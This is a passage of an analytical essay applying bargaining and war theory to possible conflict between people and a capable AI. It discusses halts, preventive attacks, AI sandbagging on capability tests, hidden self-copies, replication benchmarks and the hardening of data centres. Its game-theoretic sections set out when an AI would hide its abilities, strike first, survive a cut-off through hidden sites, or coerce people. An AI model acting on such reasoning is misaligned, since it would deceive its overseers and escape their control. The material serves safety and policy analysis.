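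A commitment problem can lead a declining country to attack a rising one early, which is called a preventive war. Fearon points out that the declining country may attack because it fears the peace it will have to accept once its rival is stronger, even if it doesn't expect the rival to attack later. In 1914, German leaders worried about Russia's growing military power. Russia might have wanted to promise restraint in the Balkans, but Fearon thinks the promise would have been too obviously unenforceable to be worth proposing. He thinks this made Germany more willing to risk a war, but not that it caused the war by itself.

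Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, showed how large a shift in power has to be to cause this. Bargaining breaks down when power shifts between one round and the next by more than the two sides would save by not fighting. Suppose a war destroys a fraction d of the resources and the rising side's chance of winning is about to increase by Δ. If both sides care enough about the future, the declining side prefers to fight now when

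Δ(1 − d) > d.

If a war would destroy a fifth of the resources, the threshold is 25 percentage points. A rise in the AI's chance of winning from 30 to 60 percent between two rounds exceeds that threshold. If the same rise is spread evenly over ten rounds, each step is only 3 points. A round lasts as long as the two sides need to renegotiate, so the same rate of AI progress is more dangerous when governments are slow to negotiate.

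Gradual change makes a fight less likely, but people could still lose their share through a series of small concessions, like those in the earlier game.

### A promise that both sides want

The numbers in this example are invented. The first number in each pair is how well people do, and the second is how well the AI does.

| What happens | First period | Second period | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
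| AI development continues | (60, 40) | (10, 90) | (70, 130) |
| People halt it now | (45, 20) | (45, 20) | (90, 40) |
| The AI promises to share and keeps its promise | (60, 40) | (40, 60) | (100, 100) |

Both sides do better if the AI keeps its promise than if people halt it. People get 100 units instead of 90, and the AI gets 100 instead of 40. But people can no longer halt the AI by the second period, and it then gets 90 by breaking its promise and 60 by keeping it. If people expect it to break the promise, continuing is worth only 70 to them, so they halt the AI in the first period and get 90.

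People can have reason to continue without fully trusting the AI. If they think it will keep its promise with probability t, continuing is worth 70 + 30t, which is more than 90 when t is above two thirds. Shortsighted officials might also continue, even if they are certain that the AI will break its promise. They would rather take the 60 units now if they give the second period less than about 43 percent of the weight of the first.

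The AI could also compensate people in advance. If it gave them 85 of the first 100 units, they would end up with 95 and wouldn't have to trust it. But this works only if the AI's later advantage is brief. If the advantage lasts two periods instead of one, halting is worth 135 to people, and even getting all 100 units up front would bring their total to only 120.

*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* includes a more detailed version of this game. In a computed example, Mohseni varied how independent the AI would later become and how much bargaining power it would have. When the AI didn't care about people, people halted it in 65 percent of cases even though both sides could have done better. Surprisingly, this rose to 86 percent when the AI cared moderately about people, because the early deal was then so good for them that they had more to lose by continuing. These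 halts disappeared only when the AI cared about people almost completely.

### Strike, wait or hide

An AI that expects people to halt it has a reason to attack first. Suppose a successful attack would give the AI in the example 150 units in total and a failed one would give it nothing. If it expects a halt, which is worth 40 to it, it should attack when its chance of success is above about 27 percent. If it expects people to let it continue, waiting is worth 130, so it should attack only when its chance of success is above about 87 percent.

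Announcing a halt months in advance could therefore be dangerous, because the AI would have a reason to attack and time to do it. A halt that people can carry out quickly is safer. But if the AI knows that people could halt it without warning, it may attack before any halt is announced.

The problem is worse if striking first makes victory much more likely. Fearon compares this to two gunslingers who would each like to shoot the other in the back, although both prefer peace to a gunfight. Repeated dealings don't help, since whoever gets shot can't retaliate in the next round. Suppose the AI would win 60 percent of the time if it struck first and 30 percent of the time if people did, and a war would cost each side 10 percent of what is at stake. No peaceful division is stable, because the first-strike advantage of 30 points is greater than the combined costs of 20. Fearon doubts that many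 real wars are this simple, and thinks a first-strike advantage usually makes other disputes harder to settle.

Hiding its growing independence is often the AI's best option. If people don't notice, they let it continue and it gets 130 instead of 40. An AI that fears a halt therefore has a reason to look weak, whereas in the bluffing described earlier, a dependent AI exaggerated its ability to survive in order to win a concession.

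Even an AI that wanted to prove its strength might have trouble doing so safely. Before the war of 1904, Russian leaders believed they would almost certainly defeat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put the odds at fifty-fifty. Japan had good private information about both armies, but Russia would have had no reason to believe Japan's claims, and revealing the Japanese war plan would have made it harder for Japan to win. An AI with a secret stock of spare chips would have a similar problem, because showing people the stock would also show them what to destroy.

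### When concealment doesn't prove hostility

Mohseni proves that in some circumstances it would be a mistake to conclude that an AI is hostile because it deliberately did badly on a test of its abilities. People who discovered that an AI had done this would probably draw that conclusion.

In the model, people can't infer an AI's intentions from its abilities, and they would halt any AI they knew to be highly capable. Highly capable AIs are rare enough that people let an AI continue if it looks weak. Let V be the value to the AI of continuing and η the chance that evaluators catch it hiding its abilities. If the AI's direct loss from hiding is less than (1 − η)V, every highly capable AI hides its abilities. Even a friendly one does so, because it expects people to halt it if it is honest.

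For example, suppose people gain 10 units from a weak AI and 20 from a capable friendly one, but lose 80 to a capable hostile one. If 40 percent of capable AIs are hostile, people lose 20 units on average by letting an AI continue when they know it is capable, so they halt it. Suppose also that evaluators catch one in four AIs that hide their capability, and that continuing is worth 40 units to the AI. A capable AI then hides its capability if hiding loses it less than 30 units. People will trust a test result that an AI is weak as long as no more than 40 percent of all AIs are capable. When evaluators catch an AI hiding, the chance that it is hostile is still 40 percent.

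The result depends on hiding only slightly lowering the payoff of friendly and hostile AIs alike. If developers successfully trained an AI to be honest, deception might lower its payoff much more than a hostile system's. Concealment could then be evidence of hostility. Better tests also help, because if evaluators caught three out of four AIs that hid, hiding would be worthwhile only if it lowered an AI's payoff by less than 10.

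Mohseni recommends against basing the decision to halt on capability alone, since this gives every capable AI a reason to hide. People could also look at an AI's physical independence, which AI Impacts expected to be easier to spot than deception. Inspectors could count chip factories and repair robots without the AI's cooperation, although they could more easily miss a small stock of parts or a private power supply.

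### Why an AI might be harder to bargain with than a country

The philosopher Simon Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, applies these theories to conflict between people and AI systems with roughly human-level abilities. He thinks the usual causes of war would be especially strong in such a conflict.

He expects the two sides to disagree about who would win. Nobody can convert a score on a multiple-choice benchmark into a chance of military victory, and there has never been a war of this kind to learn from. People might also be overconfident because they don't think of an AI as something that could fight or bargain. In the earlier dispute over 100 units, suppose the AI thinks it has a 70 percent chance of winning and people think they have a 60 percent chance. The AI then expects 56 units from a war and people expect 48, so no division of the 100 units can satisfy both.

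Goldstein also expects power to shift quickly, because developers keep adding computing and data, new abilities can appear suddenly, and AI systems may improve themselves. Some of the bargains would also shift power. Accepting an off switch would weaken an AI in every later negotiation, as letting it improve itself would weaken people. In 1939 Finland refused to give the Soviet Union a few tiny islands, partly because it expected Stalin to use them to press for more, and the two countries went to war that winter. For the same reason, people might be reluctant to let an AI run its own power plant, even if the plant mattered little by itself.

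Goldstein's last concern is that a war would be hard to limit once it began. He gives a game in which each side gets 0.4 if both fight a limited war and 0.1 if both fight a total one. If only one side shows restraint, it gets nothing and the other gets 0.3. A side does better by showing restraint only if it is more than 50 percent sure that the other will too. Countries have often limited their wars by using what Schelling called focal points, obvious stopping places such as a river, a coastline or the first use of nuclear weapons. These work best when both sides have similar things to lose, but an AI may have no civilians or cities, and its data centers may be in the middle of human cities.

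This seems less of a problem while an AI depends on a few large sites. People and the AI could observe a simple limit, such as leaving each other's electricity alone. Goldstein mentions a 1950s proposal that could be adapted to create such limits. Governments would publish a "price list" that matched each human city with a particular group of the AI's computers. This is an exchange of hostages, so it would work only as long as the AI valued those computers.

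### Would legal rights help?

Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, argue that current law pushes people and AI toward conflict. An AI is the property of the company that made it, so the company can delete or retrain it whenever a more obedient replacement is available. They describe this as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, even though both would be better off if neither attacked than if both did. In this game, each side gets 3,000 if both stay peaceful and 1,000 if both attack. If only one attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing.

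Legal penalties wouldn't deter an AI that already expects people to shut it down. A contract not to attack wouldn't help either, since the side that was attacked might no longer be able to sue. Salib and Goldstein also doubt that a simple right not to be deleted would be enough, because people couldn't credibly promise to respect it as the AI became more capable.

Salib and Goldstein propose giving AIs the right to make contracts, own property and sue for harm. People might, for example, pay an AI in computing time for a cancer treatment. Each deal would be small enough for a court to enforce, and an attack would end all future deals. If trade added more than 2,000 to each side's payoff from peace, neither side would benefit from attacking a peaceful partner. Each would still do better to attack a partner who was about to attack, so both would need some reason to expect peace. Salib and Goldstein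 think granting the rights would help provide one by signaling that people intend to cooperate.

Trade could also make the promise in the two-period example believable. The AI gains 30 units by breaking the promise, so it would keep it, even without a court to enforce it, if trading with prosperous people were worth more than that. For example, the AI would keep the promise if this trade were worth 40 units but break it if the trade were worth only 20. But Mohseni objects that the gains from trade shrink to nothing as the AI's dependence ends.

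Salib and Goldstein concede much of this. They set aside "high-power" AIs, which could reliably overpower humanity and might need nothing from people. They write that if the first AIs people consider for rights are high-power, the decision to grant rights makes no difference because "We are dead either way." They expect most AIs to be less powerful than this in the short and medium term, and argue that trade could stay worthwhile even for an AI better than people at every task. Their disagreement with Mohseni is therefore mostly about how long trade would stay valuable.

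Salib and Goldstein also acknowledge that giving AIs rights could merely delay a conflict and make it worse. An AI with an income could buy computing and weapons until it no longer had a reason to cooperate. They would therefore attach duties to the rights. AIs might have to disclose how they use their computing, and the law could forbid them to buy weapons or political influence, or to improve themselves without human oversight. Salib and Goldstein would also deny AIs any right to copy themselves. A ban on owning power plants or chip factories would fit this approach, since an AI could otherwise use its earnings to stop depending on humans for electricity and chips.

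Salib and Goldstein want people to keep the ability to harm an AI that attacks. Even an off switch that works only some of the time would discourage an attack. They also suggest a system that could cripple the production of advanced AI chips in an emergency, arguing that this would hurt an AI much more than it would hurt people. That is plausible while most everyday computing runs on other hardware, but the harm to people grows as they rely more on AI in their own work.

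### Moving in small steps

People could give up control gradually and check at each stage that the AI was keeping its side of the deal. They might let it run one repair depot, then ten, and stop if it broke the terms. Powell gives a reason to expect this to work, since small transfers of power need not cause a breakdown. But he also shows that it can fail when a single concession suddenly shifts a lot of power. For example, control of a mountain pass may change the outcome of a war much more than control of the farmland on either side.

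For an AI, the equivalent of the mountain pass is the last thing it can't get without people. Suppose it already has power plants, mines and repair robots but depends on people for chips. Letting it run the chip factories might look like another small step, but it would end that dependence. People would have to recognize this before taking the step, which is difficult when nobody fully knows what an AI needs.

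Staged agreements also rely on people's willingness to withhold something when the AI breaks the terms, but withholding it can encourage the AI to look for a substitute. Europe looked for substitutes when Russia withheld gas. According to the European Commission, Russia supplied 45 percent of the European Union's gas imports in 2021. In 2022, the year of its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Russia cut off several European countries and then stopped most of its pipeline deliveries to the EU. Europeans bought more gas from other suppliers, built terminals for liquefied gas and used less gas overall. By 2024 Russia's share had fallen to 19 percent, and its annual sales to the EU had dropped from 150 billion cubic meters to 52 billion.

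The cut-off wasn't the only cause, because European leaders had already decided to reduce their dependence after the invasion. Europe could also buy from an existing world market. An AI looking for advanced chips has far fewer alternatives, so it would probably take longer to replace its suppliers. But Russia's pipelines had given it leverage for decades, and that leverage shrank by more than half within three years of Russia using it.

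This is a reason not to cut off an AI over minor disputes. Even the regular test disconnections suggested earlier might prompt it to seek backup power. People could reduce this risk by checking after each test whether the AI is gaining new sources of supply, and by saving their strongest measures for threats serious enough to justify losing some leverage.

### Binding the AI while people can still halt it

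Mohseni recommends securing commitments from AI systems while people can still halt development. In the two-period example, an AI facing a believable threat of a halt would gain 60 units by binding itself to share. Once people can no longer halt development, the AI has no reason to offer the same terms.

A commitment has to keep working after the AI becomes stronger, and perhaps cleverer than whoever enforces it. Laws need an enforcer, and if people can no longer do the job, another AI or something built into the AI itself has to do it. Either way, people are relying on an AI's values, and a settlement based on leverage was supposed to avoid that.

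The AI could instead agree to stay dependent. Fearon notes that a rising country sometimes has an incentive to give away or limit the sources of its new strength, because this can prevent an attack. An AI might accept a limit on its robots, or leave all chipmaking to people. If the limit kept the AI's second-period payoff at 60 instead of 90 and the rest went to people, they would get the same terms as if the AI had kept its promise, without having to trust it. They would only have to check that it stayed within the limit.

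Such an arrangement would give up some of the benefits of automation, and any company or country that ignored the limit could gain an advantage. It would also create a commitment problem for people. An AI that stayed dependent would be exposed to their later demands, so it would have to believe that they wouldn't halt it anyway once they had what they wanted.

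## What changes when copies run outside human control?

A deal that keeps an AI dependent on people works only if those people know which computers the AI has. Replication would make that harder to know, because copies of the AI would be running on machines its developers don't control. People might still be able to stop some copies. If a copy rents space in a commercial data center, the cloud company can disconnect it as soon as somebody notices, but a copy in an unknown building with its own generator is much harder to stop.

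Copying might preserve the AI's weights, enough computing capacity to act, or the means to rebuild an industrial economy. Each reduces human leverage by a different amount. In the earlier example, an AI with a long-term goal has a 30 percent chance of success if it holds back and a 60 percent chance if it attacks and keeps its computers. The figures for what it could still achieve after a cut-off are invented.

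| What the AI still has after a cut-off | Its chance of success then | A cut-off deters if it is more likely than |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 50% |
| Weights only | 2% | 52% |
| Weights and a little computing | 15% | 67% |
| Weights, computing and the means to rebuild | 30% | No cut-off deters it |

Weights are the easiest part of an AI to preserve. When Patel suggested that a huge model would be hard to hide, Shulman replied that hard disks are cheap. But weights are useless without chips to run them, so saving them barely changes the AI's calculation. Hidden copies matter mainly because an AI that promised to delete them couldn't prove that it had deleted them all.

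### Twenty hidden sites

Suppose an AI runs in a known data center with 500,000 chips and has 20 hidden sites with 64 chips each. People disconnect the data center and search for the other sites, with a 90 percent chance of finding each one. They have only about a 12 percent chance of finding all 20 (0.9 multiplied by itself 20 times), so the AI has about an 88 percent chance of surviving at one or more sites. But on average only two sites remain, with 128 chips in total, or about one for every 3,900 the AI had in the data center.

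A better search would make survival much less likely. If people had a 99 percent chance of finding each site, at least one would survive only 18 percent of the time. The AI would need about 210 sites to get back to 88 percent, and each extra site would need chips, electricity and a building that someone might notice.

The example also assumes that finding one site doesn't help people find the others. If all the chips came from the same dealer, one set of sales records might reveal every site. In the extreme case, people have a 90 percent chance of finding all 20 sites and a 10 percent chance of finding none. The AI then has only a 10 percent chance of surviving, although the average number of surviving chips is still 128.

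A surviving site might not be able to run the AI. Shulman told Patel in 2023 that the leading chips had 80 or 160 gigabytes of fast memory. A model with 80 terabytes of weights would need 1,000 of the 80-gigabyte chips or 500 of the 160-gigabyte chips to load. A site with 64 chips could store the model but not run it.

Current models may be small enough to fit on a 64-chip site. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*, reports that some of the largest are thought to have more than 5 trillion parameters, the numbers that make up the weights. At one byte per parameter, 5 trillion parameters would fill 32 of the larger chips, so the site could run one copy with memory left over. That copy could also work on many tasks at once, because these chips calculate very fast for the amount of memory they have.

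An AI could save more memory through distillation, which means training a smaller model to reproduce what a larger one can do. Shulman said a distilled model loses some abilities but can keep the ones it needs for a particular job. A model that controls military equipment, for instance, doesn't need most of the abilities of a general chatbot. Patel mentioned versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion that were about a tenth of the original size. But distillation also requires computing power, so an AI would do better to prepare its smaller models before it lost the data center.

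The early vulnerability that Shulman described might not last, because an AI could later design chips with different properties and spread them more widely. Still, hiding a large amount of computing is much harder than hiding some. If people's chance of finding each of the 20 sites fell to 50 percent, at least one site would almost certainly survive, but the AI would keep only 640 chips on average, about 0.13 percent of what it had in the data center.

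This is one reason to act before an AI has made hidden copies. Shulman saw the concentrated chip supply chain mainly as an opportunity for governments to regulate AI in advance, and expected it to be less useful once a takeover attempt was under way.

### When is a small remnant enough?

A small surviving copy can carry out a threat if most of the work is already done. The AI might have used its data center to prepare an attack, so the hidden copy only has to decide to go ahead. In that case a few chips could be as dangerous as 500,000. Other threats need continuous work, such as directing thousands of robots, running captured factories or adapting to people's defenses. The AI would probably have to abandon these if it lost nearly all its computing.

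The difference can determine whether people should cut the AI off. In the earlier ultimatum example, people lost 40 units by giving in and 100 if the AI attacked. Suppose they lose 5 units by disconnecting the data center and searching for the hidden sites, and the AI attacks if enough of its sites survive.

| Hidden sites needed for the attack | Chance that enough survive | Expected cost to people of a cut-off |
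|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88% | 93 |
| 2 | 61% | 66 |
| 3 | 32% | 37 |
| 5 | 4% | 9 |

People do better to give in if the threatened attack needs only one or two sites, and to cut the AI off if the attack needs three or more, even though the average number of surviving chips is the same in every row. People therefore need to know what the attack requires as well as how much computing the AI has hidden.

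A hidden site that can carry out the attack alone gives the AI a second-strike capability, because people can no longer prevent the attack by acting first.

Even if the remnant could attack, it might not choose to. If it draws power from the public grid, a collapse of supply would still threaten it. But at one kilowatt per chip, a 64-chip site needs only 64 kilowatts, which generators or solar panels could supply.

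The remnant also has less to lose than the original AI, since people have already taken almost all its computing. People could give it a reason to hold back by leaving the data center intact and offering to restore some of that computing if the remnant reveals itself. This offer would be risky because the AI has just threatened mass death.

An AI might also claim to have hidden copies when it has none. People couldn't easily disprove this, because an unsuccessful search might only mean the copies were well hidden. An AI that did have hidden copies could support its claim by revealing one site where a copy was running. Losing one site would matter little to an AI with 20, but revealing it wouldn't prove that there were any others.

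### Can current models copy themselves?

Researchers have tested some of the abilities an AI would need to create and maintain hidden copies. The UK AI Security Institute's *RepliBench* (2025) divides replication into obtaining the weights, obtaining money or computing, setting up a copy, and keeping it running outside human control. The institute tested seven leading models on 20 kinds of task. Given ten attempts, the best model had more than a 50% chance of succeeding on 15 kinds of task, and on nine when it was given the hardest versions. Models were good at obtaining computing but struggled to set up copies and keep them running.

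On 11 of these 20 evaluations, success rates rose from under 5 percent for the best model in early 2023 to over 60 percent for two models by summer 2025, according to the AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*. The institute still thought models were unlikely to succeed in real conditions, where they would have to complete several steps in a row undetected. If an AI had a 60 percent chance of completing each of four independent steps, it would complete all four only 13 percent of the time.

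Palisade Research, which ran the shutdown tests described earlier, tested the whole process in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026). A model had to break into another computer and start a working copy of an AI there. Claude Opus 4 succeeded in 6 percent of attempts and the later Opus 4.6 in 81 percent. OpenAI's GPT-5 succeeded in none and GPT-5.4 in 33 percent. Qwen3.6-27B, which is small enough to run on consumer hardware, matched GPT-5.4 and in one run spread through four machines on three continents.

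These results exaggerate what the models could do in practice. Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* reports that the researchers told the models to replicate and gave them deliberately vulnerable targets. Jeff Watkins, an AI consultant quoted in the article, doubts that a model as powerful as Anthropic's Mythos could currently replicate itself, because it needs so much hardware. Moving hundreds of gigabytes across a monitored company network would probably also attract attention.

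Smaller models are easier to hide, but they are worse at replicating. *Self-Replicating Language Models* (2026) describes a test in which models tried to write self-copying programs whose copies would also copy themselves. Five of nine flagship models succeeded, as did two of seven open-weight models with 14 to 32 billion parameters. None of the 18 smaller or compressed models that the researchers ran on their own machines succeeded.

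In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, Anthropic researchers Zhou and Freeman (2026) tested whether models could spread through a simulated network of eight cheap household devices. Of the open-weight models they tried, only GLM-5.2, a fairly large one, completed the whole process, reaching all eight devices in four of five trials. They estimated that a small model would match it by the end of 2026 if progress continued at its past rate.

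The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026) summarizes the limits of this test. GLM-5.2 was too big for the simulated devices, so it directed the copying from a separate server. The devices also required no login, so the success rate is an upper bound. Gregory Kurtzer, founder of the Rocky Linux software project, wrote on X that the researchers had engineered the experiment to succeed. His criticism seems fair against the claim that household devices will soon host self-copying AI, but less convincing against the broader trend, which also appears in the British and Palisade tests.

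Another of Zhou and Freeman's experiments shows how little computing a surviving copy might have. They split a 26-billion-parameter model across 15 Android TV boxes costing about $55 each. The model ran, but produced only 0.39 tokens, or fragments of words, per second. At roughly three quarters of a word per token, a 500-word answer would take almost half an hour.

An AI might make up for some of this slowness by running many copies. Zhou and Freeman expect a replicator of this kind to double every few days. If it started with 15 devices, doubled every three days and never ran out of vulnerable devices, it would have more than 15 million in two months. Together, they could do a lot of computing on a job that divides into small independent pieces. But a million slow copies of a small model may still be unable to solve a problem that requires a large one.

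Unlike copies in a data center, copies on household devices such as TV boxes would have no central off switch, so shutting them down deliberately would be very difficult. But they would stop soon after the grid did, so an AI that survived only on these devices would still depend on the people who run the power stations.

### How efficiency changes the calculation

As software improves, a hidden site with a fixed number of chips can do more. A widely quoted estimate puts the gain at about sixfold a year, but it applies to training models and shouldn't be used for running them. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimated how quickly the computing needed to train a model of a given ability was falling. Its range ran from no improvement to fiftyfold a year, and it left out distilled models, which are among the most likely to end up on hidden computers.

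Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) estimated in *The Price of Progress* that better algorithms make models about three times as efficient to run each year. They measured the cost of reaching a given test score, using open-weight models to limit the effect of competition on prices, and then removed the effect of cheaper hardware. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) combined a similar estimate with three based on training to get about 2.5-fold a year. He warns that existing estimates differ by a factor of ten.

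The choice of figure makes a large difference after a few years. An AI that needs 1,000 chips to run today would need 37 after three years if the number fell threefold a year, few enough for one of the hidden sites. If the number fell 2.5-fold a year, the AI would need 64, which would only just fit. Using the sixfold figure by mistake would give an estimate of five.

Even the threefold figure may overstate the hardware savings, because it measures the cost of doing a task, which can fall without reducing the memory needed. Many recent models use only part of their weights for each word they produce. This saves calculation, but the site still has to store the whole model.

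Training estimates matter if the remnant tries to build a more capable successor. If training one took 100 days on 500,000 chips, the same work would take 128 chips about 1,070 years. If training efficiency improved sixfold each year for three years, it would then take them about five years. The AI would have to learn the more efficient methods from published research or discover them itself with very little computing.

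Whether efficiency makes hidden copies more dangerous depends on what the AI is trying to do. If an attack requires a fixed level of ability, the hardware needed shrinks every year. According to Epoch AI, a gaming GPU costing less than $2,500 could run models that matched the best in the world from 6 to 12 months earlier. The real lag may be longer, because developers often tune small models to do well on tests. But if the pattern continued, a desktop computer might be able to run a model with a given ability within a year or two of that ability first appearing in a giant data center.

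If the AI instead has to outthink people who have AI systems, efficiency gains help it much less, because the defenders get the same gains and have thousands of times as many chips. The defenders can also afford to run the best models. Gundlach and colleagues found that the price of running frontier models was rising 3- to 18-fold a year, even as any given level of performance became cheaper. A 64-chip site would therefore become more capable but fall further behind the best models.

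Gains in efficiency also make monitoring harder. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) notes that inspectors have to monitor a growing share of the world's computing to detect the training of equally capable AI. It cites efficiency gains of about threefold a year from better algorithms and 1.3-fold from cheaper hardware. Together these would reduce the cost of the cluster needed for a given capability from $30 million to about $500,000 in three years. Far more organizations can spend $500,000 without attracting notice, so inspections limited to large data centers would gradually miss more of the training they were meant to detect.

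### Could an AI carry the means to rebuild?

Hidden computing lets an AI keep thinking after a disaster, but it doesn't replace the mines, factories and power plants that people ran. Shulman described an industrial "seed" that would replace them. He argued that mutual destruction would no longer restrain an AI that had a few of these seeds in remote places, because it could wreck everything else, including its own data centers, and then rebuild.

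Shulman said the seed would only have to produce more parts than it lost to decay. It could work less well than today's specialized supply chains. Suppose 8 percent of its equipment wears out each year. If it builds new equipment equal to 7 percent of its stock each year, it slowly disappears. At 10 percent it doubles in about 35 years, and at 30 percent in about three and a half. A patient AI might accept the slower rate.

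But the seed has to make every kind of part it can't store or salvage. A facility that could reproduce everything except chips would grow only until its chips ran out or wore out.

A seed built with current technology would have to be very large, but Shulman suggested that advanced technology might shrink it, much as digital storage lets people keep the text of an enormous library without the physical books. He imagined something like a future 3D printer that could make most of what it needed. The library comparison only partly holds, because a reader needs only the words, while a chip factory has to purify silicon and etch it. An AI with perfect instructions for both steps would still need the furnaces and machines.

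The demand is somewhat less extreme if the AI can run on stored chips while it builds a factory. AI Impacts warned about this gamble, which would become more attractive with each industrial process the AI learned to carry out on a small scale. The restraint could therefore weaken well before anyone built a complete seed.

A large seed would be much easier to find than a room of chips. If an AI had three seeds and people had a 90 percent chance of finding and disabling each, at least one would survive only 27 percent of the time, compared with 88 percent for the 20 hidden computing sites. But a surviving computing site would leave the AI with 64 chips until it could get more, while a single working seed could eventually replace everything the AI had lost.

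## What changes if the AI's facilities, or human society, are hardened?

Instead of relying on hidden copies, an AI could harden its main data centers, making them more difficult to damage or cut off. People could also harden their society against the attack the AI threatens. Either change takes away something the other side can threaten, and nuclear strategists found that this can make a standoff more dangerous.

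### Why protecting missiles and protecting cities have opposite effects

In the 1950s, the United States relied mainly on bombers to deter a Soviet attack. RAND researchers argued in a 1954 paper that the Soviet Union would probably attack only if it was highly confident of destroying most of them. They concluded that bombers able to survive an attack would deter one, and called vulnerable bombers "an urgent invitation." In *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, Albert Wohlstetter (1958) complained that people confused deterrence with matching the enemy's weapons. He argued that deterrence depended on how much would be left to strike back with, because a single outdated bomb could destroy many modern jets and missiles.

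Protected weapons also give leaders time to think. In a passage of *Arms and Influence* reproduced by the blog Isegoria, Schelling explained that missiles in hardened silos and submarines don't depend much on warning because they can survive an attack. A government doesn't have to launch such missiles within minutes of an alarm that might be false.

Protecting cities has a different effect. Suppose two countries have 1,000 warheads each, and one builds a defense that stops 90 percent of incoming warheads. If its rival fires all of its warheads, 100 get through. But if the defended country strikes first and destroys 90 percent of the rival's warheads, the rival has only 100 left to fire back, and 10 get through. The defense is most useful to a country that strikes first. The rival knows this, so in a crisis it has a reason to attack before it loses its weapons.

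The rival can also build more warheads. In *Thinking About America's Defense*, Glenn Kent describes a study he led for the US government on ways to limit the damage from a Soviet attack. The study found that the Soviet Union could overwhelm any such program with a larger attack, which would cost less than the program. American policy then put more emphasis on a secure second strike.

This reasoning lay behind the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1972. Under the treaty, neither country could defend its whole territory (Department of State, 1972). Each could have two defended areas at least 1,300 kilometers apart, one around its capital and one around some of its missile silos, with no more than 100 interceptors in each. The treaty therefore let both countries protect some of the weapons and leaders needed for retaliation, but left most of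 their people exposed.

The official aims of the *Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems* (1972), stated in its preamble, were to curb the race in offensive weapons and reduce the risk of nuclear war. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation (2017) credits the treaty with helping to make later cuts in both arsenals possible, until the United States withdrew in 2002.

### An AI's computers are both its missiles and its cities

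A government can protect its missile silos and leave its cities exposed because they are in different places. An AI's data centers both run its attack and are what it would lose if people retaliated. Hardening them protects the AI's ability to attack and also removes the target people could threaten. An AI could separate these roles by leaving its main data centers exposed and relying on small hidden copies of itself to retaliate.

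People's position is more like a nuclear power's, because they can protect their means of retaliating without protecting everyone else. Those means are the switches and the officials who can order computing or electricity to be cut off.

The table shows what happens when each side is either vulnerable or secure. A secure side can survive the worst the other can do. For an AI, this means surviving the loss of electricity and computing supplies, whether they collapse or people deliberately cut them off, so physically protecting its facilities is not enough. Suppose the two sides have 100 units to divide if they stay at peace. If bargaining fails, a vulnerable side ends up with nothing, and a secure side keeps what it can produce alone: 50 for people and 30 for the AI.

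| | Human society is vulnerable | Human society is secure |
|---|---|---|
| **AI facilities are vulnerable** | Mutual hostages (people 0, AI 0) | Human control (people 50, AI 0) |
| **AI facilities are secure** | AI ultimatum (people 0, AI 30) | Independence (people 50, AI 30) |

When each side holds hostage something the other values, both prefer almost any peaceful division to a fight. Neither can easily make a threat of deliberate all-out attack believable, but both can still use limited threats and brinkmanship.

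If only the AI is secure, it can withstand a refusal and people can't. It won't accept less than 30 units, while people would accept almost anything, so the AI can issue an ultimatum. If only people are secure, they can disconnect the AI without fearing retaliation, so it has to accept nearly any terms they offer.

If the AI's facilities and human society are both secure, neither side can ruin the other. People can get 50 units alone and the AI can get 30, so they have only 20 left to bargain over. This security protects people from extortion but leaves them little influence over what the AI does next.

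The period when people or an AI are hardening their defenses can be more dangerous than the time before or after. If people are a year away from being secure, an AI that relies on threatening them may attack before they finish. People likewise have a reason to halt an AI that is a year away from securing its facilities.

The missile defense treaty is a weak argument for leaving human society exposed. It asked two governments to accept equal risks, but people have no reason to give an AI the power to kill them in return for power over its computers. Vaccines and food reserves would also save lives in disasters unrelated to AI. It is better to build such protections steadily and early, before an AI is strong enough to exploit a delay.

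### When vulnerable computers invite an attack

An AI may attack first to prevent humans from cutting off its computing or electricity. Hardening its data centers would reduce this incentive, but it would also protect the AI if it attacked and failed.

Suppose peace is worth 40 units to the AI, and it thinks people will soon cut it off with probability z. If it attacks first, it has probability w of disabling the switches in time, which is worth G. If the attack fails, people cut it off. A cut-off leaves it with R, which is zero if its facilities are unprotected. Attacking is worth wG + (1 − w)R and waiting is worth 40(1 − z) + Rz, so the AI does better to attack when

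z > 1 − w(G − R) / (40 − R).

The table assumes that the AI has an even chance of disabling the switches. It shows how likely a cut-off must seem before the AI attacks.

| What a successful attack is worth | Unprotected facilities (R = 0) | Hardened facilities (R = 20) |
|---|---|---|
| 30, less than peace | 63% | 75% |
| 50, more than peace | 38% | 25% |

Hardening an AI's facilities makes it less likely to attack if it would do so only out of fear, because being cut off would harm it less. But an AI that would rather win a fight than stay at peace becomes more likely to attack, because it would lose less if it failed. People probably won't know which kind they are facing, so letting the AI protect its computers would be a gamble.

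Hardening the switches works against both kinds of AI. If the AI's chance of disabling them falls from 50 to 20 percent, the thresholds for unprotected facilities rise to 85 percent for the fearful AI and 75 percent for the ambitious one. Hardening could mean putting several independent switches at each site, with operators who don't all work in the same building. The nuclear equivalent is moving missiles into submarines.

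People can also make an unprovoked cut-off less likely. For example, the law could require several officials to approve a long cut-off when there has been no attack, but let any one of them order it once an attack has begun. This rule would give an AI less reason to fear a cut-off if it behaved well, without protecting it if it attacked. However, it might make people too slow to respond to an attack the AI was preparing in secret.

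### Ways to harden a data center

An AI becomes less dependent on people only if hardening replaces something they supply. Some forms of hardening protect a building without doing this.

| Form of hardening | What it replaces | What the AI still needs from people |
|---|---|---|
| On-site generation | The public grid | Fuel in many cases, repairs, chips |
| Dispersed or remote sites | Nothing, though many sites are harder to cut off | Power, repairs, chips |
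| Robotic maintenance | Technicians | Power, chips, parts for the robots |
| Orbital data centers | The grid, land and cooling water | Launches, ground stations, chips |

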